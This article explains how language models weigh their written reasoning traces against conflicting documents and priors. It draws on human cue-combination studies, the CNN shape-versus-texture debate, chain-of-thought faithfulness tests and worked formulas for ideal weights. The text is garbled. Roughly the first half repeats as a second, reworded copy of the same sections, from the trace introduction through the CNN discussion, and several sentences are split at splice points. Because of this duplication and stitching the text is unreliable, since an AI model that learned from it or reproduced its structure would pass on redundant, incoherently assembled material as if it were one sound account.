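# How much weight language models give their own written reasoning when other evidence disagrees

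## Written reasoning as one source of evidence among several

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace (a trace, for short). In the answer stage that follows, the model produces its final answer with the trace in its context. The context also holds the user's question and often a document, and the model has whatever it learned in training. These sources usually support the same answer, in which case nobody can tell from the answer how much each one influenced it. To find out, researchers make the sources disagree and see how the answer changes. Psychologists developed this method decades ago to study the human senses.

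Li, Shi and Li (2026) give a simple example in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They changed the birthplace in a passage about the television host Jimmy Fallon and gave the passage to Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google, which wrote a reasoning trace that arrived at the false birthplace. The researchers then restored the original passage, kept the trace, and asked for an answer. When the model answered directly after the trace, in the block where it does its thinking (continuation), it repeated the false birthplace. When the researchers sent the same trace and the original passage as ordinary text in a new request (a separate answer call), the model gave the true birthplace.

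When a model's reasoning is stored and reused, it can conflict with newer evidence. For example, if a model reasons from a price list in the morning and somebody corrects the list at noon, the model's answer that afternoon has to rely on either its earlier reasoning or the corrected list.

### How a trace can influence an answer without deciding it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, as reading tokens and predicting the next one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one, which is added to the text for the next step. The model produces its written reasoning, or trace, this way, and then its answer.

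Li and colleagues write the two stages as two draws from the same model. The trace *r* comes from p(*r* | *q*, *C*₁), where *q* is the question and *C*₁ is the context while the model reasons. The answer *a* comes from p(*a* | *q*, *C*₂, *r*), where *C*₂ is the context when the model answers. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are normally the same, but they differ in the Fallon case because the researchers restored the passage between the two draws.

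In the second expression, the answer depends on the trace as well as on the question and the document. The trace can shift the probabilities a great deal, and a model that has just written "so he was born in" some town will very likely name that town. But nothing in the procedure forces the answer to agree with the trace. The trace may also have changed nothing, even though it comes before the answer, because the model may have been certain of its answer before it started writing the trace.

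Perception researchers call any source of information about a quantity a cue. In this sense, the trace and the document are both cues to the answer. So is the model's background knowledge, which often acts as a prior, meaning the answer a model leans toward before it reads the evidence or the trace. Priors show up even in simple tasks. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine language models to estimate quantities such as the ratio between two line lengths. One model, Llama-4 Maverick, gave estimates that leaned toward the middle of the range, as people's estimates do.

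Fallon's biography was probably in the model's training data, so the prior agreed with the restored passage in the Fallon example, and both could have contributed to the correct answer in the separate call. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse swap, in which the trace came from the true passage and the model was given an altered passage when answering.

### Conflicts between cues in human perception

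When a textured object rotates, a viewer can judge its depth from the motion of its surface and from the gradual change in its texture. In *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion cues*, Young, Landy and Maloney (1993) separated the two cues by changing one slightly so that it disagreed with the other, then measuring how much the perceived depth shifted with it.

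The same three researchers, Landy, Maloney and Young, had described the procedure in a 1990 report, *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. A computer drew two half-cylinders covered in dark spots, rocking back and forth side by side. In one, motion and texture specified the same depth. In the other, motion always specified 6.6 cm while texture specified anything from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The viewer said which cylinder looked deeper, and the researchers varied the depth of the consistent cylinder to find where the two looked equal. Perceived depth, measured this way, increased linearly with the depth specified by texture, by 0.62 cm for each extra centimeter.

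That slope is the weight of the texture cue. A cue's weight is how far the response moves when that cue changes, relative to how far it moves when the others change. There is little evidence for the 1990 figure, since the only full subject was Young, one of the experimenters. The 1993 paper also supported a weighted average and found that noise in either cue shifted weight toward the other.

A viewer who believed the texture on 62% of trials and the motion on the rest would produce the same average. But such a viewer's choices should become more erratic as the cues move apart, and Landy and colleagues found that their subject's did not. The response curves shifted sideways and kept their shape. This check is seldom possible with language models. A question about where someone was born, for example, has no answer halfway between two towns, so a weight can only describe how often, or with what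 probability, the model gives one answer rather than the other.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, vision scientists at Berkeley, extended the method to two different senses and predicted the weights in advance. Four people judged the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and forefinger, using devices that pushed back like a solid object. Ernst and Banks degraded the visual signal by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise from none to severe.

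They began by testing each sense alone. By touch, people could tell two bars apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds give the reliability of each cue, which is usually defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. An ideal observer is a calculated benchmark that combines the cues in the statistically best way, weighting each by its share of the total reliability. Given these thresholds, it would give sight a weight of roughly 0.8 when the image is clean and roughly 0.15 when it is noisiest.

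The experimenters then made the seen bar up to 6 mm taller or shorter than the felt one, and people compared this bar with a second one whose seen and felt heights matched. The experimenters found the height at which the second bar seemed equal to the first. When the image was clear, this height was close to the seen height. As the visual noise increased, it moved toward the felt height by about the predicted amounts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each bar was presented. People also judged height more precisely with both senses than with either alone.

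Later work complicates the human result. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 people judged more precisely with sight and touch together than with their better single sense, but the group fell short of the ideal observer. The size of the conflict also matters. Ernst and Banks kept theirs below 11%, and none of their subjects noticed it. If five cues place an object two meters away and a sixth places it at twenty, a sensible observer ignores the sixth, and Landy and colleagues saw some sign of this in their data. According to *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration*, a weighted average predicts the precision of both adults and six-year-olds well when sight and touch differ slightly, but overestimates it when they differ a lot. A false birthplace is a large conflict by this standard, so the weight measured with one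 may differ from the weight the trace has in ordinary use, when trace and document differ only slightly in emphasis.

The most transferable idea in Ernst and Banks is that the right weight for a source depends on how reliable it is compared with the other evidence. Their subjects were right to rely on sight when the image was clear and to stop when it was not. Likewise, a model that relies heavily on its written reasoning makes a mistake only if that reasoning is less reliable than the evidence it overrides. Researchers have begun to apply this standard to models that take in both text and images. Xie and Alanwar found that six such models ranked the cues in order of reliability but adjusted too little, with slopes 11 to 82% of the ideal observer's.

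### Shape against texture in image classifiers

The first well-known use of cue conflict on neural networks involved pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers repainted images in the style of other images to make pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard network, ResNet-50, gave the plain photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby, but gave the repainted cat a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

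The researchers made 1,280 such images across 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly on their own, so a network that ignored an object's shape in these images had been able to recognize that object in its original image. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50 the figure was 22.1%. The other three networks also favored texture, by margins from slight to large. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, where texture no longer predicted the label, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The same architecture could therefore prefer either cue, depending on its training data.

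For years people took this to show that CNNs depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network prefers, not how much it relies on each. A network may pick the more conspicuous cue when two disagree and still need the other one for ordinary pictures. They also criticize the images, because the supposed textures carried color and bits of local shape and filled the background as well as the object. The human subjects answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have pushed them toward shape. Experimental evidence supports the complaint about the background. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the texture took up more of the image.

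Burgert and colleagues instead measured reliance by removing one kind of information from normal pictures and recording how much accuracy survived. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the picture was shuffled in large blocks, which breaks up the overall outline. Shuffling in smaller blocks, which also destroys local shape, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network relied mostly on local shape. A more modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62%.

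Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that nobody had checked whether the two kinds of damage were equally severe. A large drop in accuracy can mean that the network needed the missing information, or just that the operation badly degraded the image. They built an index of how much an operation makes categories harder to tell apart, then compared blurring (which removes texture) with warping (which disrupts shape) at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested now lost more accuracy from blurring. This does not quite overturn the earlier result, because they replaced shuffling with warping and so changed the operation as well as its strength. I think it is still open whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture, if the question can be asked at all without specifying the operation.

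## Written reasoning as one source of evidence among several

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace (a trace, for short). In the answer stage that follows, the model produces its final answer with the trace in its context. The context also holds the user's question and often a document, and the model can draw on what it learned in training. Most of the time these sources point to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show how much weight the model gave each one. To measure this, researchers make the sources disagree and see which one the answer moves toward. Psychologists developed this method decades ago to study the human senses.

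In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) changed the birthplace in a passage about the television host Jimmy Fallon. Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google, read the altered passage and wrote a reasoning trace that arrived at the false birthplace. The researchers then restored the original passage, kept the trace, and asked for an answer. When the model answered directly after the trace, in its thinking block (continuation), it repeated the false birthplace. When the researchers sent the same trace and restored passage as ordinary text in a new request (a separate answer call), it gave the correct birthplace.

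When a model's reasoning is stored and used again later, it can conflict with newer evidence. For example, suppose a model reasons from a price list in the morning and somebody corrects the list at noon. In the afternoon, the model has to base its answer on either its earlier reasoning or the corrected list.

### How a trace can influence an answer without deciding it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes as reading tokens and predicting the next one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the text for the next step. The model produces its reasoning trace this way, and then its answer.

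Li and colleagues describe the two stages as two draws from the same model. The model first draws the trace *r* from p(*r* | *q*, *C*₁), where *q* is the question and *C*₁ is the material in the context while the model reasons. It then draws the answer *a* from p(*a* | *q*, *C*₂, *r*), where *C*₂ is the material in the context when it answers. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are normally the same, but they differ in the Fallon case because the researchers restored the passage between the two draws.

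In the second expression, the answer depends on the trace as well as the question and the document. The trace can shift the probabilities a great deal, and a model that has just written that someone was born in a particular town will very likely name that town. But nothing in the procedure forces the answer to agree with the trace. Although the trace comes before the answer, the model may have been certain of its answer before it started writing the trace, in which case the reasoning changed nothing.

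Perception researchers call any source of information about a quantity a cue. In this sense, the trace and the document are both cues to the answer. The model's background knowledge is also a cue, and it often acts as a prior, meaning the answer a model leans toward before it reads the evidence or the trace. Priors appear even in simple tasks. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked nine language models to estimate quantities such as the ratio between two line lengths. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates leaned toward the middle of the range, as people's estimates do.

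In the Fallon example, the model had probably seen Fallon's biography in training, so its prior matched the restored passage, and both could have contributed to the correct answer in the separate call. Li and colleagues therefore also ran the swap in the other direction, pairing a trace from the true passage with an altered passage at answer time.

### Conflicts between cues in human perception

A viewer can judge the depth of a rotating textured object from two cues, the motion of its surface and the gradual change in its texture. Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion cues*, separated the effects of the two by making one cue differ slightly from the other and measuring how much the perceived depth shifted as a result.

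The same three researchers, Landy, Maloney and Young, had described the procedure in a 1990 report, *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*. A computer drew two half-cylinders covered in dark spots, rocking back and forth side by side. Motion and texture specified the same depth in one cylinder, while in the other, motion always specified 6.6 cm and texture specified anything from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The viewer said which cylinder looked deeper, and the researchers varied the depth of the consistent one to find where the two looked equal. This matching depth rose linearly with the depth specified by texture, by 0.62 cm for each extra centimeter.

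That slope is the weight of the texture cue. A cue's weight is how far the response moves when that cue changes, relative to how far it moves when the other cues change. The 1990 figure is based on very little evidence, because the only full subject was Young, one of the experimenters. The 1993 paper also supported a weighted average, and reported that noise in either cue shifted weight toward the other.

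A viewer who believed the texture on 62% of trials and the motion on the rest would produce the same average as one who blended the two cues. Landy and colleagues could distinguish them because the first viewer's choices should become more erratic as the cues move apart. Their subject's choices did not; the response curves shifted sideways but kept their shape. This check is seldom possible with language models. If the evidence points to two different birthplaces, for example, no answer lies between them, so a weight can only describe how often, or with what probability, the model chooses one over the other.

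In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, two vision scientists at Berkeley, extended the method to two different senses and predicted the weights in advance. Four people judged the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and forefinger using devices that pushed back as a solid object would. Ernst and Banks degraded the visual signal by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise from none to severe.

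They first tested each sense alone. By touch, people could tell two bars apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds measure the reliability of each cue, which is usually defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. An ideal observer is a calculated benchmark that combines the cues in the statistically best way, weighting each by its share of the total reliability. Given these thresholds, it would give sight a weight of roughly 0.8 with the clean image and roughly 0.15 with the noisiest.

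The experimenters then made the bar that people saw up to 6 mm taller or shorter than the bar they felt, and had them compare it with a second bar on which the two senses agreed. They measured the height of the second bar at which the two bars seemed equal. When the image was clear, this height was close to the seen height. As the visual noise increased, it moved toward the felt height by about the predicted amounts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was presented. Their judgments were also more precise with both senses together than with either alone.

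Later work has complicated the human result. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 24 of 30 people judged more precisely with sight and touch together than with their better single sense, but the group as a whole fell short of the ideal observer. The size of the conflict also matters. Ernst and Banks kept theirs to 11% at most, and none of their subjects noticed it. If five cues place an object two meters away and a sixth places it at twenty, a sensible observer ignores the sixth, and Landy and colleagues saw some sign of this in their data. According to *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration*, a weighted average predicts the precision of both adults and six-year-olds well when sight and touch differ slightly, but overestimates it when they differ a lot. A false birthplace is a large conflict by this standard, so the weight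 measured with one may not be the weight the trace has in ordinary cases, where trace and document differ only slightly in emphasis.

The idea from Ernst and Banks that carries over best is that the right weight for a source depends on how reliable it is. Their subjects were right to rely on sight when the image was clear and to stop when it was not. Similarly, a model that relies heavily on its trace goes wrong only if the trace is less reliable than the evidence it overrides. Researchers have begun to apply this standard to models that take in both text and images. Xie and Alanwar found that six such models gave more weight to more reliable cues but adjusted too little, at 11 to 82% of the ideal observer's slope.

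### Shape against texture in image classifiers

The first well-known use of cue conflict on neural networks tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They repainted images in the style of other images to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard network, ResNet-50, gave the original photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby and the repainted version a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

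They made 1,280 such images across 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly on their own, which ruled out the possibility that a network ignored a shape because it could never recognize that object. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's matched it 22.1% of the time. The three other networks also favored texture, by margins from slight to large. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. This showed that the same architecture could favor either cue, depending on its training data.

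In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion many readers drew from this, that CNNs depend on texture. They argue that a forced choice between two cues reveals which one a network prefers, not how much it relies on each. A network may pick the more conspicuous cue when the two disagree and still need the other for ordinary pictures. They also criticize the images, in which the supposed textures carried color and bits of local shape and filled the background as well as the object. The human subjects answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them toward shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the complaint about the background with an experiment in which ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the background came to resemble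 the texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead measured reliance by removing one kind of information from normal pictures and recording how much accuracy survived. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they shuffled the picture in large blocks, which breaks up the overall outline. When they used smaller blocks, which destroys local shape too, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network relied mostly on local shape. With a more modern training recipe, it kept 62% in the small-block test.

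Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that one cannot compare these losses directly. A large drop in accuracy can mean that the network needed the missing information, or just that the operation badly degraded the image. They built an index of how far an operation blurs the differences between categories, then compared blurring (which removes texture) with warping (which disrupts shape) at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested now lost more accuracy from the removal of texture. But Jiang and colleagues used warping instead of shuffling, which changed the type of operation as well as its strength, so their result does not quite overturn the earlier one. The dispute about CNNs is still open, though both sides accept the distinction between preference and reliance.

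The score itself has drawn criticism too, because it counts only the answers that match one of the two cues and reports how they divide between shape and texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore scores the same as one that recognizes them in 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because the CNNs in their study, when they could choose from all the ImageNet labels, named the shape in only 4% of the original conflict images and the texture in 21%.

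Tests on traces have the same difficulties. A trace often states its conclusion in the last line, while a document may contain the same fact somewhere in ten paragraphs, so the trace is already the more conspicuous cue. Deleting the trace also removes a different amount of information than deleting the document, so the resulting losses are hard to compare. A ratio of trace-following answers (those that only the trace supports) to evidence-following answers (those that only the current evidence supports) does not show how many answers followed neither.

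### The first tests on traces

Most work on traces starts from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. The researchers could not observe this directly, so they altered traces and checked whether the answers changed. They collected 100 traces from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, then asked the model for the single most likely answer given what it had written. The traces averaged about four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

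One test cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Another test planted an error in one sentence of the reasoning trace and had the model continue from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find what share of the whole people owns at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. The corrupted trace had 20% in place of 24%. The model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, and 7.2% was still an option. In this small conflict between the trace and the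 question, the model followed the trace.

Lanham and colleagues used the remaining tests to examine why a trace raises accuracy. They replaced the whole text with rows of dots to check whether the model benefited only from the extra computation that more tokens allow, and accuracy did not rise. They also had a model reword the trace to check whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. For this model, the benefit therefore seems to have come from the plain meaning of the trace.

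On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the written reasoning, and so relies on it less. Their results on addition problems fit this explanation, since reasoning changed fewer answers when the sums were easier.

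An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without its reasoning, so the trace and the prior nearly always agreed. When two cues agree, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, however much weight each carries. Planted errors come closer to creating a real conflict, but the model wrote the rest of the trace itself after the error, so it could correct the error before answering. A low score may mean that the model disregarded a bad trace or that it had already corrected the trace.

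Researchers still use these tests, sometimes interpreting the results more strictly. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the filler test that replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same, whether the trace was redundant or the model ignored it.

### Whether a trace helps and which source wins

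Whether a trace helps depends on its contribution, which is accuracy with the trace minus accuracy without it on the same questions and evidence. This is different from how often the trace changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, although LogiQA ranked second, after AQuA, in how much answers depended on the trace. The reasoning on LogiQA must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

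Testing which source a model follows requires a trace and a rival cue that point to different answers. Li and colleagues distinguish trace use, which is how much a model benefits from the trace, from conflict response, which is how it resolves such disagreements. They found that continuation and a separate answer call gained similar accuracy from the same traces but resolved conflicts very differently. Neither property determines the other. A model might answer much more accurately with its trace, yet follow a document whenever the two disagree. Another might know the answers well enough to gain nothing from reasoning, yet repeat whatever conclusion the trace contains, including a false one that someone else inserted.

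## How to calculate the weight of a source

When the answer is a number, the weight of a trace takes one line of arithmetic. Take an invented example in which a model has to say how long a delivery run takes. A document gives a rough figure of 40 minutes and describes the route. The model's trace works through the stops and the traffic and concludes that the run takes 60 minutes. The model then answers 52. The weight on the trace is the distance from the evidence to the answer, divided by the distance from the evidence to the trace:

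weight on the trace = (answer − evidence value) / (trace value − evidence value)

In the example, the trace's weight is (52 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the evidence. The trace's weight would be 0 if the answer were 40 and 1 if it were 60. An answer of 65 would give 1.25, which usually means that something besides the two figures influenced the answer.

Small conflicts make this estimate noisy, because the calculation divides by the gap between the sources. Suppose the model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 4 minutes for reasons unrelated to either source. A weight calculated from one answer then has a standard deviation of 0.2 when the sources are 20 minutes apart, but 0.8 when they are 5 minutes apart. Researchers who want conflicts small enough to resemble ordinary use therefore need many more trials.

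### Correcting for a prior

The formula also gives the wrong weight when the model has a prior. Suppose the model in the example leans toward 30 minutes, because most delivery runs take about that long, and gives this prior a fifth of the total weight. It blends 52 with 30 and answers 47.6. The formula then gives the trace a weight of 0.38, although the model still divides the remaining four fifths 60 to 40 in favor of the trace.

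We can solve this by changing each source separately and measuring how much the answer changes. If the trace value rises by 10 minutes while the evidence value stays the same, the answer rises by 4.8 minutes. If the evidence value rises by 10 minutes instead, the answer rises by 3.2 minutes. The trace accounts for 4.8 of the total 8 minutes, a share of 0.6, as before. The prior doesn't affect this result because it stayed at 30 throughout.

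Perception researchers face the same problem because people's responses also drift toward the middle of the range. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* (Aston, Negen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a common method, regressing the response on the size of the conflict, then underestimates the weight. The paper reanalyzes data from 30 adults who located a target by sight and sound. Adding a term for the drift reduced the share who seemed to underweight the cues from 67% to 43%. Language models need the same correction if they drift toward the middle, as Llama-4 Maverick did.

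### The ideal weight when errors are independent

Whether a weight of 0.6 is too high or too low depends on how reliable the two sources are. Suppose that, over many questions like the invented one, the errors in the documents' figures have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the errors in the traces' conclusions have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and both average zero. The error variances are then Vₑ = 100 for the evidence and Vₜ = 25 for the trace.

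If the answer gives the trace a weight *w*, its error is *w* times the trace's error plus (1 − *w*) times the evidence's error. When the two errors are independent, the variance of the answer's error is

*w*²Vₜ + (1 − *w*)²Vₑ

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *w*Vₜ = (1 − *w*)Vₑ, and therefore

ideal weight on the trace = Vₑ / (Vₑ + Vₜ) = (1/Vₜ) / (1/Vₑ + 1/Vₜ)

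The second form is the ideal observer's rule that Ernst and Banks tested on sight and touch. In the example, the ideal weight is 100/125, or 0.8, and the ideal answer is 56.

The model that answered 52 gave its trace too little weight by this standard. At the ideal weight, the answer's error has a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. At the model's weight of 0.6, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the same as for the trace alone. The model would have been just as accurate, on average, if it had ignored the document and given the trace's answer.

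To use the formula, a researcher has to measure the reliability of each source alone, and drift toward the middle distorts this measurement too. Aston and colleagues simulated an observer whose estimates have a variance of 4 but who moves each one halfway to the center of the range. The variance of the raw errors is more than 150, because it includes the systematic shift. The scatter around a fitted line is only 1, because the shift also squeezes the responses together. Dividing that scatter by the square of the line's slope, which is one half here, recovers the 4. Without this correction, the document could look far more reliable than it is if the model drifts strongly when it has only the document.

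### Errors that the trace shares with the evidence

The derivation assumed that errors are independent, which is rarely true for a trace because the model computed it from the evidence. If the document in the example leaves out two stops, its rough figure will be too low, and so will the conclusion of a trace that worked through the listed stops. Agreement between the document and the trace is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who timed the run separately.

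Let *r* now stand for the correlation between the two errors, and Sₑ and Sₜ for their standard deviations. The variance of the answer's error gains a third term:

*w*²Vₜ + (1 − *w*)²Vₑ + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*SₑSₜ

Setting the derivative to zero again gives

ideal weight on the trace = (Vₑ − *r*SₑSₜ) / (Vₑ + Vₜ − 2*r*SₑSₜ)

The result is well known in fields that combine imperfect estimates. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of economic and other forecasting, credits Bates and Granger with working out the optimal weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) derives the formula by the steps above. Physicists use it to combine measurements from different experiments.

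If the errors in the example correlate at 0.5, then *r*SₑSₜ is 25, and the ideal weight is (100 − 25) / (125 − 50), or 1.0. The best answer is now 60, and the document's figure should get no further weight. The error of the model that answered 52 has a standard deviation of about 6.1 minutes, compared with 5 if it had repeated the trace. A researcher who assumed the errors were independent would wrongly conclude that a model which always repeats its trace overweights it, at 1.0 against an ideal of 0.8, when the model is answering as well as any weighted average could.

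Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, shows that the less reliable source gets zero weight when the correlation *r* equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 5/10. At higher correlations its weight is negative. With a correlation of 0.8, the ideal weight is 1.33 on the trace and −0.33 on the evidence, and the ideal answer is about 67 minutes, higher than either source's estimate. This is because the evidence tends to err in the same direction as the trace but by more, so when it comes out 20 minutes lower, both are probably too low. Lista warns that the result in this range depends heavily on the exact correlation, so a rough estimate of *r* is not a good enough reason to fault a model for failing to answer 67.

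A shared source of error can also leave the trace with no weight. Suppose the trace only copies the document's figure and adds its own slips, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The variance of its error is then 125, and its covariance with the document's error is 100, the same as the document's variance, so the formula gives the trace an ideal weight of zero. A trace should get weight when it improves on what the model would have answered directly from the document, for example by combining several passages or doing a sum correctly.

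A researcher can estimate the correlation from questions with known answers by recording the error of the model's answer from the document alone and the error of the trace's conclusion, then correlating the two across many questions. But the estimate applies to ordinary use, in which the trace comes from the document the model is now reading. In a conflict test, the experimenter has usually changed the document after the model wrote the trace, so the trace no longer comes from the document the model is reading. If nobody tells the model about the change, a weight that suits ordinary use may be wrong for the test.

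### Averaging and copying

A model can produce a weight of 0.6 for a source by switching between sources instead of averaging them. Suppose one source indicates 60 and the other 40. If the model answers 60 on 60% of trials and 40 on the rest, its mean answer is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, the same as for a model that answers about 52 every time.

With the invented reliabilities and independent errors, the model that averages has a mean squared error of 25, while the model that copies has one of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100, or 55. The copying model would do better to copy the trace every time. A researcher can also distinguish the two models by converting each answer to its own weight and plotting the results. Averaging produces a single hump near 0.6, while copying produces spikes at 0 and 1.

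Studies of people use the same check. *The Development of Audio-Visual Integration for Temporal Judgements* describes copying as a mixture, in which the observer reports one sense with some probability and the other sense the rest of the time. This mixture could fit the youngest observers' responses well. In *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making*, Aston, Nardini and Beierholm (2023) fitted a model with a separate switching probability for each of their 30 subjects. The switching probability averaged about 0.2, which suggests that most subjects were combining the cues.

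With language models, the result also depends on how the software picks each token. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to answering 60 and 0.4 to answering 40. If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, the observed weight is 0.6. If it always takes the most probable answer, the model answers 60 every time and the observed weight is 1. Many experimenters prefer the second method because its results are repeatable.

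Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found nearly this pattern. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, which was often wrong, and always took the most probable output. Models gave the proposed answer on 78 to 100% of trials when they assigned it a probability above one half, and on 2 to 7% when the probability was below one half. A small change in probability near one half can therefore make a model seem to have switched completely from following one source to following the other.

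### A model for answers that are not numbers

For questions about birthplaces and other categories, a source's weight describes its effect on the model's probabilities. Percentage points are an awkward unit for this effect, because a source that moves a model from 50% to 60% has much less influence than one that moves it from 89% to 99%. Researchers instead use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 60% gives 0.41, 89% gives 2.1 and 99% gives 4.6.

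Log-odds are also convenient because Bayes' rule becomes addition. The log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before plus a term for the evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this form to describe how a model's leaning changes as its context fills with examples. A trace adds one more term:

log-odds of an answer = prior ± evidence effect ± trace effect

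Each effect is positive when its source supports the answer and negative when it supports the alternative. The weight on the trace is the trace effect divided by the sum of the two effects.

Estimating these quantities requires a crossed design, which pairs each version of the evidence with the trace written from each version. Suppose the delivery question now offers only two options, 40 and 60 minutes, and the researcher runs 100 trials for each of the four combinations of evidence and trace. The counts below are invented.

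| Evidence | Trace | Formula for the log-odds of 60 | Trials answered 60 | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | prior − evidence effect + trace effect | 60 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 40 | prior + evidence effect − trace effect | 10 | −2.20 |
| 60 | 60 | prior + evidence effect + trace effect | 98 | 3.89 |
| 40 | 40 | prior − evidence effect − trace effect | 0 | no finite value |

Each effect has opposite signs in the two conflicting cells, so adding the cells' log-odds cancels both effects. Half the sum is the prior, −0.90, which means the model leans toward 40 to begin with. Half the difference between the cells is the trace effect minus the evidence effect, 1.30, so the trace is the stronger source. Testing only one direction would have been misleading, because the model followed its trace on 60% of trials when the trace's answer was 60 and on 90% when it was 40.

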